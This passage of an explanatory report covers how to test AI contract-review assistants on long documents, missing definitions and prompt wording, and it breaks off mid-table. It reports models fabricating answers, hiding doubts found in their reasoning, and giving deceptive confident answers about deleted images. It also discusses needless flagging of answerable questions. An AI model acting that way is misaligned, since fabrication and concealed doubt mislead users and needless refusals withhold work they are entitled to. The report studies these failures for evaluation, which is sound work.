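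Testing two kinds of padding at the same length helps separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors. Suppose an assistant scores 95% on 10-page contracts, 90% when the contracts are padded to 100 pages with blank space, and 80% when they are padded to 100 pages with distractors. Then length accounts for about 5 points of the loss and the distractors for another 10.

The best-known length test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long run of essays and asks a question that the sentence answers. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the software company Chroma, notes that recent models do almost perfectly on this test, but that it mostly tests word matching. A variant called NoLiMa avoids shared wording between the question and the needle. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the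 needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. This adds a second factor besides length, because the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. NoLiMa requires such outside knowledge for 72.4% of its question-and-needle pairs.

The tester also has to decide where to put the passage. Earlier researchers found that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the start or end. If the answer moves from page 3 to page 90 as the contract grows, the tester can't tell whether a change in performance comes from the contract's length or the answer's position. To prevent this, the tester can place the passage at the same relative positions, such as the start, middle and end, at every length.

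Some popular tests lengthen the input by enlarging the problem itself. In OpenAI's GraphWalks, the model receives a list of links between points in a network and has to find, for example, all the points a certain number of steps from a given start. A longer input means a larger network, with more links to follow. Hong and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of a harder task. A tester who wanted to measure only the effect of length could keep the network small and pad the input with unrelated text.

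### Losses from length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied how input length affects performance when the model has no trouble finding the evidence. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, school maths, multiple-choice questions, and programming.

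In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as it did without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Overall, they reported accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%.

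They then removed possible causes one by one. When they replaced the essays with blank space, the losses were generally smaller, but at 30,000 tokens both models still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on addition. In one example, the model calculated that *x2* equals 100 but wrote three steps later that it did not have the value of *x2*. Even when they moved the evidence to just before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

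The last of these tests masked the padding, so the model could use only the evidence and the question. Its input was the same as in the short version, except for a gap of up to 30,000 positions between the two parts. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school maths and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which exposes models to some positions in a text more than others.

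The results for commercial models are much more mixed. This table gives their accuracy without padding and with 30,000 tokens of blank space between the evidence and the question.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% → 100% | 90.2% → 85.4% | 100% → 100% |
| School maths | 87.8% → 80.8% | 95.3% → 89.3% | 83.2% → 89.4% |
| Multiple choice | 82.4% → 81.4% | 82.2% → 14.6% | 81.9% → 78.0% |
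| Programming | 68.3% → 65.2% | 90.2% → 85.4% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini did no worse on addition, and Gemini improved on school maths. The paper's range of 13.9% to 85% evidently doesn't cover these results.

Claude's figures need particular caution. Its addition and programming scores are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error. The repeated scores are probably the programming ones, because all the other models' addition scores are whole percentages. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Claude's multiple-choice score of 14.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses may have contained no usable choice, which would be a different kind of failure from poor reasoning.

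The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that length alone harms the performance of two small models, but only weak evidence about larger ones. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so they can't rule out that these models failed to find the relevant text.

Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages, and then to send it a new request containing only those passages and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, a widely used long-input test, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points, and the smaller models missed the evidence so often that the remedy made their results worse. The method depends on the model copying everything it needs, which for a question about a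 contractual deadline may include a definition of "Business Day" from 80 pages earlier.

### What the padding contains

Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Their company, Chroma, sells software that searches document collections and passes only the relevant excerpts to a model, so a finding that long inputs worsen performance suits its business. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

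Performance fell as the padding grew, even though the needle and question stayed the same. It fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The better models could handle these less similar pairs at short lengths, so the pairs themselves were not too hard. The needle's position made no notable difference in this simple task.

One question in the distractor tests asked for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate. The distractors included advice from a professor and the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. When they failed, Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. These results rest on one needle for each of two subjects, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably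 than its size.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) of Nvidia instead held the length at about 128,000 tokens and changed the task. The model receives a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters and must find five in a row that are in alphabetical order. A near miss is such a run with one pair swapped. The table gives accuracy on 100 items per version, with each model set to high reasoning effort.

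| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find it among eight scattered near misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find it with the near misses grouped beside it | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest run in the list | 23% | 12% | 2% |

Eight near misses are enough to ruin a nearly perfect score, but only when they are scattered. Jain and Velingker suspect that grouped near misses form a distinctive region that leads the model to the right place. Asking for the *longest* run is harder than asking for a run of five because the model has to rule out every other candidate. In contract review, "find the termination clause" resembles asking for a run of five, while "find the shortest notice period anywhere in this agreement" resembles asking for the longest run.

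Token counts also don't fully measure how much there is to search. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Two contracts of equal length can differ in the same way if one has twice as many clauses, so testers should record the number of clauses as well as pages.

The starting score of 92% is higher than the 62% in the table because the run that scored 92% let the model write up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, instead of 16,000. Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure across the models. A length test that doesn't report its output limit is hard to interpret, because a lower score could come from a tighter limit rather than poorer reading.

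Scattered near misses did less harm when the lists came from real documents. Without near misses, Claude Opus 4.6 found the run 61% of the time and GPT-5.4 found it 36% of the time, both less often than on the other lists. Adding near misses lowered Claude to 49% and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. Jain and Velingker didn't repeat the tests on short lists, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty depends on length.

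### Larger collections and invented answers

Company archives raise a related problem, because each added document may be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test that distinguishes the two cases. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which supplies AI software to companies. RIKER fills a database with invented people, properties and transactions, then uses templates to turn the data into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the facts come first, testers know the answer to every question and can generate a new collection that no model has seen in training.

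The 32,000-token collection has 110 documents, the 128,000-token collection has 369, and the 200,000-token collection has 637. Some questions are about a single document, such as what the monthly rent is in one lease. Others require combining information from across the collection, such as how many leases one landlord has. The table gives accuracy at the three lengths.

| Model | Single document: 32K, 128K, 200K | Aggregation: 32K, 128K, 200K |
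|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4%, 94.0%, 88.8% | 92.6%, 80.8%, 59.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2%, 89.4%, 80.5% | 85.5%, 61.3%, 52.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6%, 83.4%, 75.5% | 87.5%, 51.9%, 46.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6%, 91.4%, 47.3% | 86.6%, 69.1%, 19.6% |

Qwen3-Next's performance on single documents barely changes with length, and nearly all of its decline comes from aggregation. Larger collections have more leases to count, so that decline reflects difficulty as well as length, as in GraphWalks. Qwen3-Next's small rise at 128,000 tokens is probably due to the choice of questions, which differ between collections. Using the same seeds at every length would have avoided this.

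Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 got worse. The median loss was 10.4 points, and losses ranged from 3.2 to 28.3. The one model that improved, Llama 3.2 1B, scored below 30% at both lengths. The 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower at that length than at 32,000.

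RIKER also measures fabrication. Some of its questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the collection, or about details that a particular document leaves out. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models. GLM-4.6 was the extreme case, rising from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000 and 71.6% at 200,000. High accuracy on answerable questions does little to rule out fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions.

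According to Roig, even the best models fabricate more than 10% of the time at 200,000 tokens. This is true of the 11 models tested at that length, but they exclude the strongest model at the two shorter lengths, GLM 4.5, which fabricated only 1.2% and 3.2% of the time there but does not support inputs of 200,000 tokens. However, these figures use the best temperature for each model, so a customer who hasn't tuned that setting may see more fabrication.

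The larger number of questions in the second study also matters. In the first study, only about 11 of the 110 questions at 32,000 tokens tested fabrication, and Qwen3-Next fabricated answers 40.9% of the time. In the second, its fabrication rate at the same length was 7.0%. Anyone plotting the first results would have concluded that Qwen3-Next fabricates far less in longer documents, because its rate at 128,000 tokens was 9.6%.

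### From 8,000 tokens to a million

Roig's tests stop at 200,000 tokens and leave out the leading commercial models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 26 models, including leading commercial ones, at eight lengths that double from 8,000 to a million tokens. The researchers are from Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company that made none of the models tested.

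ATLAS has three basic tasks, including GraphWalks, and four closer to practical use: answering questions from a large set of passages, learning to classify from examples, understanding code, and remembering long conversations. An eighth component uses documents at their natural lengths and has no curve. For each of the other seven, Huang and colleagues average the score over the range:

average score = Σ (gap between neighbouring lengths × mean of the two scores) / total range

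Because each test length is double the last, the range from 512,000 to a million tokens accounts for about half of the million-token average. The formula weights the scores as if inputs were spread evenly over all lengths. Few organisations receive inputs like that, and one whose documents are mostly short should use the scores at individual lengths instead.

| Model | Basic tasks, average to 128K | Basic tasks, average to 1M | Practical tasks, average to 128K | Practical tasks, average to 1M |
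|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 77 | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 79 | 66 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 66 | 75 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82 | 57 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 59 | 64 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 46 | 70 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 (without reasoning) | 43 | 17 | 46 | 10 |

Newer models' scores fall less as documents get longer, as a comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 shows. The two are nearly equal up to 128,000 tokens, but over the full range GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points on the basic tasks and by 8 on the practical ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improves on Opus 4.5 by even more over both ranges. Still, all 26 models in the study have a lower overall score over the full range than up to 128,000 tokens.

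Models that start with similar scores can decline differently as documents get longer. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lose about the same number of points each time the length doubles. Beyond 128,000, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash continue to decline gradually, losing 5 to 15 points by a million tokens. Others drop suddenly. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7's fell from 30.1 to 7.0.

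Some of these drops may have little to do with how well the model reads. When an input exceeded a model's context window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, which may have removed the answer. A company would face the same problem in practice if its software shortened documents without warning, but the remedy would be a larger window or a shorter document rather than a model that reads better. Testers should therefore record whether the model received each input in full.

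The flattening also varies by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for classification from examples stayed at 98 over the full range, but its average for retrieval (finding and returning the right passage) fell from 85 to 50. GPT-5.2 also averaged 98 for classification, while its retrieval average fell from 88 to 47. Code was less sensitive to length in most models. The relevant results for contract review are those for retrieval and question answering, the two abilities that declined most.

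Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out too late for any of these studies. Their performance may decline even less as documents get longer, but the history of Claude Opus 4.7 is a reason not to assume so.

### A newer model with a worse long-document score

ATLAS measures retrieval with multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). Google introduced the task, and OpenAI released a public version. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, that the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing. Several requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular response, such as the second tapir poem, with a given code in front.

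A response without the code scores 0. Otherwise, the score measures how closely the response matches the original text. It equals 1 minus the difference between the two, calculated with the measure Golsefid used for altered problems, so a perfect copy scores 1. ATLAS accepts only exact matches.

Mai and Attia used MRCR and four other tasks to test ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. They capped all inputs at about 128,000 tokens, so their leaderboard gives only one point on each model's performance curve. That is enough to compare models at that length, but not to show where any of them starts to fail.

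Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 tests the model on long inputs with MRCR and GraphWalks. On the version of MRCR with eight identical requests, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% at 256,000 tokens and 78.3% at a million. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 59.2% and 32.2% at the same lengths. These figures come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's report, and the technology site All Things How lists the same ones.

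A change in how the model divides text into tokens can't explain the fall. The same text takes about 30% more tokens on Opus 4.7 than on earlier models, according to Morph's *Claude Opus 4.7*, which cites Anthropic's documentation. But Opus 4.6 scored higher at a million tokens than Opus 4.7 did at 256,000, a far larger difference in length than 30%. The change in token counts is still a good reason to measure documents in pages or words when comparing models.

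Anthropic staff have defended the model by criticising the test. In their view, MRCR stacks up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and GraphWalks is a better sign of applied reasoning. The company has been phasing MRCR out. *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's release announcement, gives some support for this defence by quoting a customer whose own tests found the model's long-context performance the most consistent of any model tested.

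The objection has some force for general use but is weaker for contract review. A supply agreement with seven amendments may contain eight versions of the same notice clause, and a lawyer may ask what the third amendment said. That question closely resembles MRCR. Replacing MRCR with GraphWalks would also make it harder to isolate the effect of length, because the GraphWalks task grows with the input. The two tests are more useful together. If a model does well on GraphWalks but badly on MRCR, one likely reason is that it has trouble telling similar passages apart.

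On the other tests in the same summaries, Opus 4.7 improved in some areas, such as programming, and got worse in others. A company that switched to it for its programming scores could have made its contract assistant worse without noticing, unless it repeated its own length tests.

### Advertised and usable length

A model's context window is the same for every task, but usable length depends on the task and on the success rate the user requires. Roig's 2026 results allow a rough calculation for, say, a company that needs at least 80% of answers to be correct across all question types combined.

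| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Usable length at a minimum of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | at least 200K |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | between 128K and 200K |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | between 128K and 200K |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | between 32K and 128K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3% | 49.9% | 46.1% | below 32K, if any |

Llama 4 Scout has an advertised context window of 10 million tokens, yet it misses the requirement at the shortest length in the study. Among the models whose scores fell between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, GLM-4.7 dropped the least, but it lost another 26 points by 200,000. A straight line through its first two scores would have predicted about 81% at 200,000 tokens instead of the actual 57%. The longest test should therefore be at least as long as the longest document the system will receive.

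The longest input a company can allow depends as much on the accuracy it requires as on the model. If the minimum is 90%, Qwen3-Next and GLM-4.6 would both qualify at 32,000 tokens and fail at 128,000. The limit also depends on the type of question. In Roig's first study, Llama 4 Maverick answered 83.4% of single-document questions correctly at 128,000 tokens, so a company that asks only such questions and accepts that accuracy could use it on inputs of that length.

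Shortening the input can raise accuracy more than switching to a larger model. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.3% at 128,000 tokens, while an updated version of Qwen3 4B, with about a hundredth of the parameters, scored 79.4% at 32,000. A company that can reliably pick out the relevant quarter of its documents may therefore get better answers by giving that quarter to a small model than by giving everything to a large one. The comparison overstates the small model's advantage because the right quarter has to be chosen first, and the test must count errors in that choice as well as errors in the answers.

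## Removing definitions and other needed information

Cutting a long contract down to its relevant parts can also remove a definition that the answer depends on. Unlike padding, this changes the correct response from a definite answer to a statement that the definition is missing. An assistant that still gives the original number fails, even though the number is correct for the full contract, because the shortened text doesn't support it.

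### Scoring answers, flags and fabrications

Accuracy counts only correct answers, so "I don't know" and an invented figure lower it equally. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows this with results from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

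A test with missing information therefore needs a three-way score:

- A correct answer is one that the document supports.
- A correct flag tells the user that the question can't be answered from the document and names what is missing.
- A fabrication is a definite answer that the document doesn't support. On a complete document, this includes ordinary wrong answers.

The opposite error is needless flagging, or declining to answer when the document contains everything needed. An assistant that flagged every question would never fabricate an answer, but it would be useless. Testers have to include complete documents as well as incomplete ones to catch this error.

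| Invented results | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 complete contracts: correct answer | 95% | 85% |
| 200 complete contracts: needless flag | 2% | 12% |
| 200 complete contracts: fabrication | 3% | 3% |
| 200 contracts with a needed definition missing: correct flag | 40% | 90% |
| 200 contracts with a needed definition missing: fabrication | 60% | 10% |

A buyer who tested only complete contracts would choose A. But suppose 5% of the company's contracts lack a needed definition. In a thousand contracts, A would fabricate about 59 answers and raise 19 needless flags, while B would fabricate about 34 and raise 114. B avoids 25 fabrications but raises 95 more needless flags, so it is the better choice if one fabrication does more harm than about four needless flags.

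Researchers often report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags, which is 90% for B. Precision is the share of flags that are right. In the test, 180 of B's 204 flags are right, or 88%, but in the thousand contracts only 45 of 159 would be, or 28%. Precision depends on the share of documents that are incomplete, so a company can't carry it over from a test to its own traffic. The rate of needless flags on complete documents doesn't depend on that share.

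### One clause in five versions

In another invented example, a services contract caps the supplier's liability at "twelve months' Fees", and a lawyer asks the assistant for the amount. The testers prepare five versions of the contract.

| Version (invented) | What the contract contains | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Defined nearby | The next clause defines "Fees" as the service charge of £20,000 a month | £240,000 |
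| Defined in an annex | The same definition, 80 pages later | £240,000 |
| Defined in two conflicting ways | The main text has the £20,000 service charge, and an annex adds a support charge of £5,000 a month | Flag the conflict and give both results, £240,000 and £300,000 |
| Undefined | No definition and no prices | Flag that the amount depends on a definition and prices that the contract lacks |
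| Undefined, with a plausible everyday meaning | No definition, but only one regular payment, a service charge of £20,000 a month | £240,000, with the assumption that "Fees" means the service charge |

The nearby definition and the annex definition lead to the same answer and differ only in distance, so they are two points on an ordered scale. The testers could add versions with the definition 20 or 40 pages away and plot performance against distance.

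A conflict, a gap and an everyday meaning are different kinds of problem, like Golsefid's five defects, so the testers should report a separate rate for each instead of plotting them on one curve. The number of missing definitions does form a scale if the definitions matter about equally. A correct flag then has to name every missing definition that the answer needs.

Each version needs its own validity check. For the version with the conflict, the testers have to check whether the contract has a clause that gives the main text priority over the annexes. Many contracts do, and such a clause would settle the conflict and make £240,000 the only correct answer. For the annex version, the testers have to confirm that the model receives the annex, because without it the contract is in effect an undefined version.

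### When an assumption is acceptable

The everyday-meaning version is the hardest to mark, because competent readers routinely fill gaps with customary meanings. Few lawyers would send a contract back because it didn't define "month"; they would read it as a calendar month. If an assistant flagged every undefined word, its users would soon get annoyed and ignore the flags. Assuming the everyday meaning of "fees" is riskier, because the parties may have meant to include one-off charges, which would raise the cap.

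The testers have to decide in advance which assumptions they will accept, or they will be tempted to accept whichever ones produce the expected number. One workable rule is to let the assistant make an assumption without stating it when custom leaves only one reading, as with "month". When one reading is by far the most likely but a reasonable lawyer might dispute it, the assistant may answer as long as it states the assumption. When several readings are plausible and lead to different amounts, it must flag the problem, though it may list the amounts.

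The scoring rule can affect the result more than the choice of assistant does. Suppose that in 100 contracts of the everyday-meaning type, an assistant flags the gap in 10, answers with a stated assumption in 60, and answers without doing either in 30. Its success rate is 10% if only flags count and 70% if stated assumptions count too. The testers should report both figures and have two lawyers apply the rule separately to a sample, because a rule that lawyers apply differently can't produce a reliable score.

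AI companies also aim for a middle course between answering everything and flagging everything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. The announcement gives no test figure for this behaviour, but it quotes an executive at Harvey, a maker of legal AI software, who found in early testing that the model "surfaces unsupported assumptions". A customer's quote in a launch announcement is weak evidence, so a company reviewing contracts should still test this itself, for example with a liability cap, where the missing answer could plainly change the outcome.

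### Noticing what is absent

A reader has to check the whole contract to conclude that it doesn't define "Fees", but can stop early if they find a definition. This is one reason to test missing definitions in long contracts as well as short ones, and it fits Roig's finding that most models fabricate more as documents get longer.

When a contract uses "Fees" without defining it, the capital letter suggests that a definition should exist. Other omissions leave no such sign. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute between the builder Perini and a casino. Their contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits, and the omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee. A reviewer can notice such a gap only by knowing what contracts of that type usually contain.

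*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests this ability directly by giving a model a text and a copy with parts removed, then having it identify the missing parts. Its subtitle, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, states the conclusion. The task is easier than contract review in one respect, because the model has the complete text for comparison, while a lawyer's assistant usually has only the incomplete one.

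High scores on retrieval tests therefore don't show whether a model will notice that information is missing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the eight-request version of MRCR at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens, which is far above the older models' scores. But MRCR always includes the passage that the model has to reproduce.

### Flaws planted in real contracts

Roy Choudhury and colleagues built CLAUSE, a benchmark of more than 7,500 altered contracts, from two public collections, CUAD (commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (mostly non-disclosure agreements). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, to plant the flaws. The prompts included a role for the model (such as contract analyst), a definition of the type of flaw, examples, and an instruction to make several changes per contract. The model also recorded the original wording, the new wording, and the location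 of each change.

The five types of flaw are ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each comes in two forms, one that contradicts another part of the contract and one that contradicts the law. In one example from the prompts, section 2 defines a client as anyone who buys the company's services, but section 8 requires a client to have an active contract of at least six months. The two definitions of "Fees" conflict in the same way.

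Another Gemini model then removed weak alterations, and three language-technology researchers approved 98.58% of the sample they checked. A legal expert confirmed that the types of flaw occur in practice, but the people who checked individual alterations were not lawyers, which is a real weakness in a benchmark about legal meaning.

The simplest task was to say whether a document contained any discrepancy. This table shows the results for CUAD contracts in which an omission creates an internal contradiction. The rates for unaltered contracts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

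| Model | "Yes" on contracts with a planted omission | "Yes" on unaltered contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 88% |

None of the four models could tell the altered contracts from the unaltered ones. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because of its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It scored 65% here, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 66%. Reporting how often the models flagged unaltered contracts would have made the problem obvious.

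GPT-4o-mini and Llama answered "yes" more often for unaltered contracts than for altered ones. Poor reading alone doesn't explain this, so the set-up or the labels may be faulty. Some of the "yes" answers on unaltered contracts may also be right, because real contracts contain flaws of their own. A company can avoid that uncertainty by having a lawyer check the contracts before removing anything.

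In another task, the models saw only altered contracts and had to say whether each had a flaw that contradicted the contract itself, a flaw that contradicted the law, or no flaw. For omissions in CUAD contracts, all four models scored between 50% and 52%, roughly what they would get by guessing between the two kinds of contradiction. GPT-4o-mini had the best score on omissions in ContractNLI, at 67%.

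The models also had to locate the flaws and explain them. Two AI judges scored the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but only from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When the flaw contradicted a law, even the best model cited the right law less than 14% of the time. A lawyer reading these explanations could easily mistake fluent writing for a thorough review. The four models are now old and were not the strongest of their time, so the results are weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

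### Models that doubt and answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of reasons for not answering. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, ask for personal opinions, or have no known answer. The category closest to a missing definition is "underspecified context", where the material lacks a needed detail. The researchers made some of these items by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

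Performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often a model abstained, meaning it declined to give a definite answer.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining when a question couldn't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop held even in maths and science. When one of them, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and the model sometimes invented the missing facts.

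*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have some internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it to the user. If so, part of the remedy is to get models to report it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, which rewards definite, correct answers. They found that standing instructions describing when to abstain raised the abstention rate without much loss of precision. The fabrication rate of a company's assistant therefore depends partly on the company's own instructions, and testers should use the same instructions that the assistant will have in use.

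These figures come from a lenient marking scheme, in which any response that expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or just said "I don't know" could count as abstaining. A contract tester who wants the assistant to name the missing definition would probably record lower rates. The marking was also imperfect, as the model that did it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

Newer models have improved only a little on this test. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-5 on 53%.

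An assistant that notices information is missing still has to work out what to ask for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that each lack one needed fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it.

| Model | Equations | Maths word problems | Logic puzzles | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 87% | 27% | 24% |
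| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 91% | 30% | 8% |

A contract that is missing its definition of "Fees" is like the maths problems, where one missing value prevents a short calculation. If "Fees" depends on "Services", and "Services" depends on an order form that nobody attached, the contract is closer to the logic puzzles. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and their scores varied greatly with the prompt. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its planning score from 8% to 34% but lowered its equations score from 95% to 74%.

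### Questions about deleted images

OpenAI tested how models respond to missing information by deleting all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this kind of situation by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarding it for responding that it couldn't complete them. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about an unavailable image. The test was therefore close to the training, which may not have taught the model to detect other omissions, such as a missing definition. This may explain why the improvement on *AbstentionBench* was so much smaller.

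Nor did the improvement last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives these rates of deceptive responses, a category that includes answering questions about missing images:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

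OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. A model that follows this instruction can't mention that the image is missing. Strict requirements can't explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient format. Deceptive responses became much rarer on ordinary traffic, so a customer who looked only at that figure would have missed the increase. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with the later figures, because the first report didn't separate strict from lenient formats.

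Later models handle some kinds of missing information better and others worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. This helped when users had already given enough information and hurt when something might be missing. The total score on the test, HealthBench, barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which the model is given a task that needs a search tool, but the tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An unavailable tool is easier to notice than a missing definition, so this result is only modest evidence about how models handle contracts.

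The strict-format result matters for contract review because companies often want an assistant's answers in a spreadsheet. If the liability cap column accepts only a number, the assistant can't use it to flag that "Fees" is undefined. The testers can run the incomplete contracts twice, once with the number-only column and once with an extra column for missing information. If the assistant fabricates far less in the second run, the company should change its spreadsheet before it considers changing its model.

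## Changing the wording and format of the prompt

The form of a request can change the result even when the document stays the same, as happened with the number-only spreadsheet column. Users vary the form all the time. For example, three lawyers might each want to know how many days' notice the supplier must give to end the agreement. One asks the contract assistant that question in full, another types "supplier notice period", and a third pastes in a client's email with the question in its fourth paragraph.

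Different wordings of a request have no natural order, so a wording test produces one score per wording instead of a curve. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines the spread as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Adding wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread of 8 points across five wordings may be a worse sign than 10 points across fifty. Testers should always report how many wordings they tried.

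### A wording test with invented numbers

Suppose the invented company's testers write ten wordings of each of 100 questions and run each wording three times, producing 3,000 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the questions fall into four distinct groups.

| Group (invented) | Questions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 78 | Right under every wording, in every run |
| Always wrong | 4 | Wrong under every wording, in every run |
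| Dependent on wording | 12 | Always right under eight wordings and always wrong under the other two |
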